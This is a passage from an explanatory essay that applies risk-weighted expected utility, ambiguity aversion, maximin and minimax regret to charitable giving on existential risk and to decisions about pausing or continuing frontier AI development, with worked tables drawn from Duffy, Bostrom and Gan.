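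The other two are stylised projects to reduce existential risk. The "risky" project does more good in expectation than the "conservative" one, but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to do harm. Duffy models each project twice, once with effects that last 100 to 1,000 years and once with effects that last 10,000 to 100,000 years.

She evaluates the projects with four models besides expected value:

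- Risk-weighted expected utility is Buchak's rule, applied to the state of the world. There are eight states, one for each combination of whether hens are suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the future.
- Difference-making risk-weighted expected utility applies the same rule to the change that the money causes, ranked from the most harmful result to the most helpful.
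- Weighted linear utility also evaluates the change, but it weights each result by how bad it is instead of by its rank. An option's value is Σ p(o) · w(o) · u(o) ÷ Σ p(o) · w(o), where the weight w is larger for worse results.
- Expected difference made counts a lower probability of catastrophe as an achievement in itself. Nobody knows how much a project changes that probability, so Duffy takes a range of estimates and gives the pessimistic ones extra weight.

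What counts as making a difference matters a great deal. The hypothetical programme described earlier, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.99 percent, succeeds under expected difference made. Under the other two difference-making models, only averting a catastrophe counts as success, so the programme almost always achieves nothing.

Rethink Priorities revised the figures in November 2023. The table shows the revised figures as rough multiples of what the same money achieves through bednets. The difference-making column uses the difference-making version of Buchak's rule, and the ambiguity columns use expected difference made.

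| Project | Expected value | Averse to the worst states | Averse to making no difference (moderate) | Averse to ambiguity (lower) | Averse to ambiguity (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long impact | 5,000 | 1,000 | Worse than nothing | 250 | Worse than nothing |
| Conservative, long impact | 2,000 | 400 | Worse than nothing | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Risky, short impact | 80 | 10 | Worse than nothing | 2.5 | Worse than nothing |
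| Conservative, short impact | 30 | 4 | Worse than nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Cage-free hens | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Shrimp, ammonia | 80 | 25 | 8 | 40 | 4 |
| Shrimp, stunning | 2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

If the effects last for 10,000 years or more, existential risk work is 5 to 100 times as valuable as the next-best project, both for someone who maximizes expected value and for someone averse to the worst states. With the shorter period, its expected value is similar to that of the hen campaigns.

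Difference-making aversion reverses the ranking. Even slight aversion makes the risky project worse than doing nothing, while the conservative one remains better than doing nothing at a low level of aversion but not at a moderate one. Duffy illustrates the levels with a choice between saving ten people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000. Someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble if the chance is above 1 percent. Someone who needs at least 3 percent would reject every existential risk project in the model. Weighted linear utility gives similar results at moderate levels. The hen campaigns do well under almost every attitude, and become harmful only at the highest level of aversion that Duffy tested with weighted linear utility.

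In the column for people averse to the worst states, the advantage of the risky long-impact project over bednets falls from 5,000 times to 1,000. This is surprising because, if extinction is the worst outcome and survival is likely, Buchak's rule should increase the value of preventing extinction relative to bednets. The fall may be because the model also counts animal suffering among the bad states, so that extinction isn't always near the bottom of the ranking. The common claim that fear of the worst strengthens the case for preventing extinction doesn't hold in this comparison, although the long-impact projects still come out well ahead.

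All these results depend heavily on the inputs, many of which Duffy describes as guesses. She assumes, for instance, that hens are 75 to 95 percent likely to be sentient and that their capacity for welfare averages 0.29 of a human's. With much lower estimates of that capacity, the hen campaigns would be less than ten times as good as bednets. The revision also lowered the conservative short-impact project's score under weighted linear utility, from about zero in an earlier table to clearly below zero.

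*Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of the series that includes Duffy's model, objects that the series covers existential risk work in general instead of specific projects. Some projects, such as influencing which values people build into the first very powerful AI systems, might have unusually lasting effects. But the review also reports that one of Duffy's colleagues, Arvo Muñoz Morán, thought a project was unlikely to keep reducing risk for more than 50 years, which is shorter than either of Duffy's two periods.

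### Why a chance of backfiring matters so much

A project backfires if it causes the catastrophe that it was supposed to prevent, or makes one more likely. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on the same team's research, describes a follow-up model in which Duffy counts only the next three generations. One scenario gives a project a 20 percent chance of affecting the risk at all, and any effect a 55 percent chance of being good. The project therefore has an 11 percent chance of lowering the risk and a 9 percent chance of raising it. If both effects were equally large, the possible harm would cancel more than four-fifths of the expected benefit. (Duffy assumes that the harmful effect would be smaller.)

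In that model, bednets are roughly competitive with projects that lower existential risk by less than 0.015 percentage points per billion dollars. Projects that lower it by more are 10 to 50 times as good as bednets. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that a billion dollars spent on AI safety would lower existential risk by 0.001 percentage points (one in 100,000), which is well within the range where bednets are competitive.

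Expected value subtracts the expected harm from the expected benefit. For someone averse to making no difference, a chance of harm much smaller than the chance of benefit can outweigh the benefit. Let s be the chance that a gift averts a catastrophe, b the chance that it causes one, and V the value at stake. Suppose this person's risk function is r(p) = pᵃ, where a is above 1.

1. The worst result is causing a catastrophe, so the calculation starts at −V.
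2. The chance of doing no harm is 1 − b, which adds (1 − b)ᵃ · V. When b is tiny, this is about (1 − ab) · V, so the running total is −abV.
3. The chance of averting a catastrophe adds sᵃ · V.
4. The gift is therefore worth about (sᵃ − ab) · V.

The harm gets a little more weight than its probability, while the benefit gets far less, because raising a tiny probability to a power above 1 makes it far smaller. For someone who needs a 3 percent chance of saving 1,000 people, that power, a, is about 1.31. The table applies this to the three actors, using Greaves and MacAskill's figures and a future of 10¹⁴ lives.

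| Actor | Chance of averting a catastrophe | Value if the act can't backfire | How many times likelier success must be than backfiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor with $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | about 7 lives | 1,800 |
| $1 billion programme | 1 in 100,000 | 27 million lives | 48 |
| Society that removes the whole risk | 1 in 1,000 | 11 billion lives | 11 |

If the donor's gift has no chance of backfiring, it is worth about three times as much as bednets. But if its chance of causing a catastrophe is more than 1/1,800 of its chance of averting one, she should prefer to keep her money. Under expected value, the gift only has to be more likely to avert a catastrophe than to cause one. A society needs a far smaller margin between the two chances than she does, because the rule penalises its one-in-1,000 chance of success much less than her one-in-ten-billion chance.

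A slightly more cautious donor might require a 5 percent chance of saving the 1,000 people. In that case a is about 1.54, and her gift is worth only 0.04 of a life even if it has no chance of backfiring.

Clatterbuck advises people who fear the worst states of the world to worry about backfiring even more than expected value maximisers do. This is sensible if a project could lead to something worse than extinction. But if extinction is the worst outcome, Buchak's rule magnifies increases and decreases in its probability equally. A project that is more likely to lower that probability than to raise it by the same amount is therefore still worthwhile.

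### Does AI safety work backfire?

Clatterbuck suggests that an action's effects are easier to predict when it makes a limited change to something we already understand. For example, it is hard to see how giving protective equipment to a hospital could make a pandemic more likely, and the equipment does some good even if no pandemic comes. Searching for dangerous viruses could help people prepare vaccines, but the findings could also help somebody start a pandemic. An action's effects are particularly hard to predict when its success depends on how other people respond.

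She tentatively ranks AI work by the same standard. Governance and evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do) look fairly safe. A pause in AI development is somewhat riskier, because less scrupulous developers might get ahead. Designing systems that can act more independently might have high expected value, but it looks bad under most kinds of risk aversion.

This ranking is probably too favorable to evaluations. To find out whether a system can do something dangerous, testers may have to let it try, and a mistake in the test setup could let it do real damage. A system that passes an inadequate test may also reach the public sooner than it would have without the test. Governance can backfire if a rule slows down careful developers more than careless ones. Even research on making systems follow instructions makes them more useful, which may encourage companies to release them faster.

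AI safety work can still do more good than harm on this view. If success is ten times as likely as backfiring, the work keeps nine-tenths of the expected value it would have with no risk of backfiring. But the difference-averse donor needs odds of 1,800 to one, and it is hard to imagine evidence about AI that would justify odds that high.

Her attitude creates the same problem for bednets. Any gift might change history in unforeseeable ways. If there is more than about a one in 50 trillion chance that buying bednets leads to an extinction that would not otherwise happen, the possible harm outweighs the 2.5 lives saved. An equal chance that bednets prevent extinction hardly helps, because the rule gives it almost no weight. Unless she ignores such remote possibilities, she may have to conclude that every gift is worse than giving nothing. This is a serious objection to the rule, and it means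 she can't count a small chance of backfiring against AI safety without also counting it against bednets.

### Unknown probabilities

Ambiguity aversion is easier to reconcile with AI safety. A simple model, which Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, use as an illustration, starts with every probability that a person takes seriously. She calculates the expected value of an option under each, and then takes

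(1 − α) × the highest + α × the lowest

where α lies between 0 and 1. Above 0.5, she is averse to ambiguity. At 1, she considers only the most pessimistic estimate.

Suppose the donor's most optimistic estimate is that her gift has a one in ten billion chance of averting an AI catastrophe, which is worth 10,000 lives. The result then depends on her most pessimistic estimate:

| Most pessimistic estimate | Expected value | When she prefers bednets |
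|---|---|---|
| Lowers the risk by 1 in 10 trillion | 10 lives | Never |
| Raises the risk by 1 in 100 billion | −1,000 lives | If α is above 0.91 |
| Raises the risk by 1 in 10 billion | −10,000 lives | If α is at least 0.5 |

So a donor can accept that nobody knows the probability to within a factor of 1,000 and still favour AI safety, as long as she is confident that her gift does at least a little good. If she isn't sure whether it helps or harms, even slight ambiguity aversion may be enough to make her reject it. This fits Duffy's results, where the conservative projects keep most of their value and the risky ones become harmful at the higher level of aversion.

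Greaves and colleagues note that this reasoning concerns ambiguity about the donor's own effect. The total value of the future is already extremely ambiguous, and there is no particular reason to think that reducing extinction risk makes it more so. Someone averse to ambiguity about that total could value the work more. Suppose the risk from AI might be anywhere between 0.1 and 10 percent, and a $1 billion programme removes a hundredth of it. For someone who evaluates options by the most pessimistic estimate, 10 percent, the programme is worth 100 billion lives, compared with one billion if the risk is 0.1 percent.

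Clatterbuck says that working on these models made her more averse to ambiguity. She noticed how much depended on whether a probability was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in a billion, when she had no information to choose between them. She suggests that people who are averse to ambiguity should pay for research to reduce their uncertainty. This seems right for AI, provided that the research could change what they do. For the donor, such research would examine whether a project might do harm, since a more precise estimate of a clearly positive effect may not change the donor's decision.

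### Should an altruist care about her own difference?

Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion are common reasons for dividing a donation among several charities, and Buchak (2023) argues in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that each can justify doing so. In a simple example like hers, a donor has $200 to give to two charities. Each charity does either one or two units of good per $100, with even odds and independently of the other. The expected value is three units however she divides the money. If the donor squares probabilities, giving everything to one charity is worth 2.5 units, and splitting the money evenly is worth about 2.6.

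This calculation assumes that the value of everything else in the world is fixed. As Tarsney showed, great uncertainty about that value can make the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant. Caution about total value may then give donors no reason to split their giving if one charity is even slightly better in expectation. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, rejects the appeal to risk aversion altogether. He thinks a person may be cautious with her own welfare, but should maximise expected welfare when she chooses for others. Buchak takes the opposite view, that we should be especially cautious on behalf of strangers. Snowden accepts that donors may have other reasons to give to several charities.

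A donor could avoid the problem of background uncertainty by caring only about the difference she makes. Greaves and colleagues argue that this is no longer benevolence, which they define as preferring one option to another exactly when it is better. In one of their cases, Jon can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 others will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one other will die. Someone who wants above all to make a big difference should hope that the landslide is severe. The attitude looks just as strange applied to oneself, since nobody would hope for a worse illness to gain more years from treatment.

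Jon can't choose the landslide, so his hope does no harm, but difference-making risk aversion can lead people to make worse choices. The next table adapts another of their cases, in which a coin toss determines how many people survive.

| Option | Survivors if heads | Survivors if tails | People saved if heads | People saved if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
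| B | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Both A and B guarantee at least ten survivors and give an even chance of at least 20, but only B offers a chance of 30. B therefore stochastically dominates A, and anyone who cares only about how many people survive should choose it. But a donor who squares probabilities and counts only the people she saves values A at 10 and B at 7.5, so she chooses A because it guarantees that she will have helped.

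The attitude can also lead to a worse outcome when several people share it. In a scaled-up version of an example by Greaves and colleagues, two donors can each fund either a safe project that saves 19 people or a risky one that saves 40 or nobody with equal probability. The two risky projects depend on opposite sides of the same coin, so exactly one will succeed. If both donors square probabilities, each values the risky project at 10 lives and chooses the safe one, and together they save 38 people. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved 40 for certain. Donors who back competing approaches to AI safety could make the same mistake if one approach is likely to work but nobody knows which.

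Aversion to ambiguity about the difference one makes can cause a similar collective failure. Suppose two people must each choose between an urn with known proportions of red and black balls and one with unknown proportions. One saves lives if a black ball is drawn, and the other if a red ball is drawn. Together they are certain to save 11 people if both choose the unknown urn, and ten if both choose the known one. If they are averse enough to ambiguity about their own impact, both choose the known urn. But Greaves and colleagues find that this attitude, unlike difference-making risk aversion, need not favour stochastically dominated options, so the case against it is weaker.

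Greaves and colleagues suspect that people have these preferences because they want their own lives to be meaningful. A donor who saves several children has done something significant, whereas one who funds AI safety will almost certainly never avert a catastrophe. Greaves and colleagues doubt that wanting such significance makes sense for someone who hopes to find meaning through benevolence, because she would be choosing a less benevolent act to feel that she had been benevolent. They don't claim that wanting it is always wrong.

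One defence of difference-making is that we usually know more about our own effects than about the total value of the world. That is a good reason to focus on estimating one's own effects, but it does not explain why a donor should be risk-averse about them. Another defence is that the difference a community makes matters more than the difference each member makes. Donors who share this concern would avoid the mistake with the two risky projects, since they would consider what they achieve together. But their aversion would then count less against AI safety, as it does under Kosonen's principle of collective difference-making. Greaves and colleagues also ask why the group should include only a few donors and not everyone, which would lead back to ordinary benevolence.

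The donor can therefore consistently choose bednets because she wants to be confident that she has helped somebody. This wish is understandable and does plenty of good, but it concerns her own role and gives the people she could help no reason to prefer her choice. It also gives a government little excuse for ignoring AI risk, because a government's purpose is to protect people, whether or not it can later show that it made the difference.

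## Maximin, minimax regret and risk-weighting applied to continuing frontier AI development

A government that could stop frontier AI development may have a substantial chance of averting a catastrophe, unlike the donor with $10,000. But stopping could also go badly, and nobody knows the probabilities well. The decision rules maximin and minimax regret avoid this difficulty because they don't use probabilities.

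### What slowing down would involve

Two sets of proposals from 2026 would slow AI development without ending it. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, lists four options for a leading developer, which Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes:

- The developer stops improving its best systems for a time and uses all its computing power to serve customers.
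- It reserves minimum shares of its computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research.
- It does its AI research with models that are, for example, nine months old, so that each new system does less to speed up the design of the next.
- Outside assessors hold the existential risk from each company below a limit, such as 1 percent a month.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also argues for slower gains in capability. He thinks this could allow an extra year or two to test AI systems, work out what happens inside them and make them pursue the goals their developers intend.

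A limit of 1 percent a month is less strict than it sounds, because the risk accumulates. A company that stayed at the limit for a year would run an 11 percent risk of catastrophe, and over 30 months the risk would reach 26 percent.

Slowing AI development is worthwhile only if somebody uses the extra time to make AI safer or to find out how dangerous it is. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful system in use, which grows with every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. If developers take the same steps more slowly, people still face the danger of every step and are also exposed to each system for longer.

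### Continue or delay

Suppose a society must choose between continuing frontier AI development and delaying it. AI is "safe" if the systems developers are on course to build would do no great harm, and "fatal" if they would kill everyone. The payoffs below are invented utilities, with extinction at 0. If AI is safe, the society misses some benefits by delaying. If AI is fatal, delay gives researchers time to find the fault, although the society ends up a little worse off than if there had been no fault to find.

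| Option | AI is safe | AI is fatal | Worst payoff | Regret if safe | Regret if fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Delay | 60 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

Maximin recommends the option with the highest worst-case payoff, which is delay. Minimax regret recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same state. The maximum regret is 40 for delay and 50 for continuing, so minimax regret also recommends delay.

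*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that maximin and minimax regret agree only in special cases, though people sometimes confuse them. The paper defines both rules by how they treat the worst case, which minimax regret measures against what was achievable. If safe AI were worth 200 instead of 100, the largest regret from delaying would rise to 140, and minimax regret would recommend continuing. Maximin would still recommend delay, however good safe AI might be.

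The other two rules need a probability, q, that AI is fatal:

1. The expected utility of continuing is 100(1 − q), and that of delaying is 60 − 10q.
2. Continuing is better if q is below 40/90, or about 44 percent.
3. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², continuing is worth 100(1 − q)² and delaying is worth 50 + 10(1 − q)².
4. Continuing is then better only if (1 − q)² is above 50/90, which means that q must be below about 25 percent.

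At a 30 percent risk, a society would continue if it maximises expected utility but delay if it squares probabilities. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, note that decision theorists agree on rejecting dominated options, but that no single way of choosing among the rest is best. Neither continuing nor delaying dominates the other, so the society must choose which rule to follow.

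Maximin is an extreme version of two attitudes that are reasonable in moderation. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* traces worst-case reasoning to aversion to unknown probabilities and aversion to risk. A society that judges each option by its most pessimistic estimate of q should delay if the highest risk it takes seriously is above 44 percent. If it takes every probability up to 100 percent seriously, it is following maximin. A society that follows Buchak's rule is also following maximin if it gives no weight to any improvement that isn't certain.

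### Why ignoring probabilities doesn't prevent fanaticism

Under minimax regret, Pascal should pay the mugger, because refusing an honest man would lose him 10¹⁸ happy days, while paying a liar would lose him only ten livres. More generally, the rule ranks a gamble above a sure good whenever the prize is more than twice as large, even if the chance of winning is one in a googol. This is more extreme than the fanaticism of expected value, under which a less likely prize has to be larger.

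Under maximin, Pascal should reject the mugger's offer, because the worst result of paying is that he ends up ten livres poorer. But if the mugger threatens to torture everyone on Earth, and paying would certainly stop him, Pascal must pay, however unlikely it is that the mugger could carry out the threat.

The same problem affects the choice about AI. Suppose somebody suggests that hostile aliens might arrive next year, and that only a very capable AI could stop them. In that state, continuing yields 100 and delaying yields 0. Both options now have a worst payoff of 0, so maximin no longer favours delay. The largest regret from delaying rises to 100, so minimax regret recommends continuing. The values that expected utility and Buchak's rule assign to each option would hardly change, because the aliens are so improbable.

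Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change what minimax regret recommends. Suppose a crash programme would yield 130 if AI is safe and −10 if it is fatal, because a hasty launch might leave a few survivors in misery. The largest regret is now 70 for delaying, 60 for the crash programme and 50 for continuing, so the society switches from delaying to continuing.

Anyone who uses these rules has to leave out absurd possibilities. Hopster, writing about the precautionary principle, finds general agreement that precaution makes sense only against a realistic possibility of harm. This restriction is sensible, but it brings back the questions of how small a probability must be before we ignore it and how finely we may divide the possibilities. It probably doesn't rule out an AI catastrophe, since even the lowest estimate considered earlier was one in a thousand. But it doesn't rule out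 a war or an engineered pandemic during a delay either.

### When maximin is reasonable

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin as a form of the precautionary principle, but only under conditions that he took from John Rawls's work on justice:

- We have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- We care little about what we could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
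- The other options have outcomes that we could hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic. His example is a choice between two options. One leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If we know nothing about the probabilities, the extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops met the conditions.

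The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts much of this but doubts that it applies often. In *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), he notes that fears about genetically modified crops now look out of date. He rejects the common objection that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk, because it assumes we have probabilities. His main worry is that a society that spent heavily to eliminate every possible catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for dangers that were slightly less terrible but 90 percent likely to happen.

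Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much we lose by avoiding it. The difference between a worst result of −5 and one of −6 might be trivial or a matter of life and death, and maximin is attractive only if the difference is important. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule a "terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but makes exceptions, including for cases where regulators can't assign probabilities. He still thinks it reasonable to take strong measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability, including one from AI, if it would be imprudent to wait and learn more.

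Whether frontier AI meets Gardiner's conditions depends on what the society would give up. Extinction clearly satisfies the condition about unacceptable outcomes. It is less clear whether the condition about probabilities is met. Sunstein doubts that anybody has a basis for choosing between 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent as the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years. But he thinks that we can usually give a range, and a range may be enough. If the society is confident that q is between 1 and 30 percent, expected utility recommends continuing, since the whole range is below its 44 percent cut-off. Buchak's rule gives no clear answer, because the range includes its 25 percent cut-off.

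The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A permanent ban would give up those gains, while a delay of a year or two would only postpone them, so Gardiner's argument supports a short delay much better than a ban. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, denies that any one decision rule captures what precaution requires, and instead offers a handful of practices from navigation. This seems right for AI too, since a society can test systems and limit its pace without committing to maximin.

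### When delay is dangerous or costly

So far, the example has assumed that delay always prevents extinction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a proposed treaty to halt frontier AI, and notes that a country that signed it in error could lose economic, scientific and medical benefits and fall behind countries that refused to sign or broke the terms. The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last two columns give the highest chance of AI being fatal at which the society should continue.

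| Change to the example | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected utility | Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Delay | Delay | 44% | 25% |
| Safe AI is worth 200 if the society continues | Delay | Continue | 74% | 49% |
| Delay carries its own 10% risk of extinction | Tie | Continue | 51% | 34% |
| People die waiting for cures, so delay yields 40 or 30 | Delay | Continue | 67% | 42% |
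| If AI is fatal, there is an even chance that a rival builds it anyway | Tie | Delay | 62% | 41% |

A 10 percent risk of extinction from another disaster during the delay raises the cut-off by about six percentage points under expected utility and eight under Buchak's rule. Caution doesn't simply favour delay, because it makes the society more worried about extinction from any cause. Both increases depend on safe AI preventing the other disaster. If the disaster would have happened anyway, the risk of it is no reason to continue development.

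In the last row, the rival is at least as careful as the society. If the rival is less careful, there is also a state in which the society's own AI would have been safe but the rival's kills everyone. The largest regret from delaying is then 100, and minimax regret recommends continuing, however unlikely that state is. The two rules that use probabilities would require the society to estimate how likely a rival is to overtake it and how much more dangerous the rival's systems are. This seems the better approach, because any pause leaves some possibility that a careless rival takes the lead.

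*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many other ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people less willing to pause later. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be sudden and harder to control. The power needed to enforce a worldwide ban could lead to lasting totalitarianism. If such a regime is worse than extinction, and continuing could not lead to anything as bad, even maximin recommends continuing.

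These dangers depend on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current lead is only a few months. A national moratorium could last longer but would carry greater risks of bureaucracy, militarisation and abuse of power. An international ban could prevent work from moving abroad but is the most likely to become permanent. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check compliance.

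### How long should people wait for superintelligence?

Bostrom's paper also estimates how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everybody now alive will die without some medical breakthrough. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A safe launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now is better than never launching as long as

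(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If a safe launch added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33 percent. The table also applies the other rules to his numbers.

| Life expectancy after a safe launch | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected years of life | Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | Never launch | Never launch | Launch below 33% | Launch below 18% |
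| 1,400 years | Never launch | Launch | Launch below 97% | Launch below 83% |

Bostrom's 97 percent is too high to be a plausible limit on acceptable risk. He notes that the risk figure can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. If a launch were certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years, but hardly anyone would call that an improvement.

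His more useful model allows people to launch later, when safety research has reduced the risk. Waiting is costly because people die in the meantime. If p₀ is the risk now, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the annual death rate before launch and m₁ the rate afterwards, the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately if this is negative. The table shows some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

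| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

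The best wait is longest when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. If people also discount future years by 3 percent a year, the best wait with a 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress rises from eight months to 2.6 years.

Bostrom overstates the harm of short delays. He assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, which gives them 40 more years on average. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of eight billion people. With that death rate, his formula gives a best wait of about 11 years instead of eight months for a 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but the correction still favours a delay of years over one of months.

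Bostrom then considers a pause after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely. Researchers could study the real system and get its help, so he expects safety to improve very quickly at first. In one scenario, the risk falls by 5 percent a year for five years before the system exists. Once it exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is about nine months if the risk starts at 20 percent and 1.3 years if it starts at 50 percent. When he adds safety tests to this scenario and lets the launch date depend on the results, the average pause rises from 1.3 to 3.2 years and the average risk at launch falls from about 20 to 17 percent.

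Bostrom summarises his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The description is fair for the years before such a system exists, but Bostrom also favours pausing at the most dangerous point, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

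An early AI launch would most benefit the old and the sick, who may not live to benefit from a later one. Young and healthy people can wait longer, so no single launch date suits everyone. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours launching sooner. He leaves out future generations, and including them favours waiting. Suppose AI could prevent every death, so that a year's delay means 62 million deaths, and that 10¹⁴ future lives depend on avoiding extinction. Maximising expected value then favours the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 1.6 million. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, and count lives instead of years, the delay would have to lower the risk by almost 0.8 percentage points.

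### Setting rules before anyone knows how well safety research works

The benefit of delay depends on what safety research can achieve in the time available, and nobody has measured this. Gan asks whether a regulator could still guarantee limits on both monthly risk and delay. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example. To keep rivals from catching up, no level of capability may arrive more than a year late, so development can last at most 30 months.

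1. Without safety research, the final system's monthly risk would be about 57 times the limit, so research has to halve the risk about 5.8 times.
2. At the assumed productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. Meeting the limit therefore takes at least 17.2 months.
3. Since 17.2 is 57 percent of 30, the regulator can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed.

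Under Gan's main policy, the developer works only on safety at first and then follows the full-speed path. Computing power keeps growing during the wait, so the path then uses a smaller share of it and leaves more for safety. The version with the most safety research leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe at the lowest productivity that fulfills both promises. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

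This worst-case reasoning is more defensible than plain maximin because the guarantee must hold only for every level of productivity the regulator can't rule out, not for every state somebody can imagine. The regulator still has to decide what to rule out, and an overly optimistic choice would make the guarantee worthless.

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), applies minimax regret to the same problem. In its model, a regulator must fix how a company divides its computing power before learning how safety research works. Among the fixed divisions that Gan tests, committing early does only slightly worse than knowing the answer in advance, unless safety research also makes AI more capable. In a separate calculation with known productivity, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the risk of catastrophe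 from 75 to 51 percent, or to 14 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over 18 months, and new capabilities arrive on their original dates. A society therefore has options between continuing unchanged and delaying, and under any rule it should consider them before choosing either.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who doesn't know how a company learns about the dangers of a new technology. People learn both by using the technology and by waiting, but they can't undo its spread. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a speed limit that adapts as evidence arrives performs robustly however the company learns, and keeps open the option of stopping later. They also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because continued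 development taught people a great deal. This hindsight is weak evidence about whether continuing was the right decision at the time, because a society that takes a 10 percent risk of extinction will survive nine times out of ten, whether or not the risk was worth taking.

Gan's percentages come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, so they illustrate how the rules work but don't predict what a real pause would achieve. The model also represents competition only as a fixed deadline, which means it can't show whether a rival would respond to a pause by slowing down too, making a longer delay safer, or by trying to take the lead.
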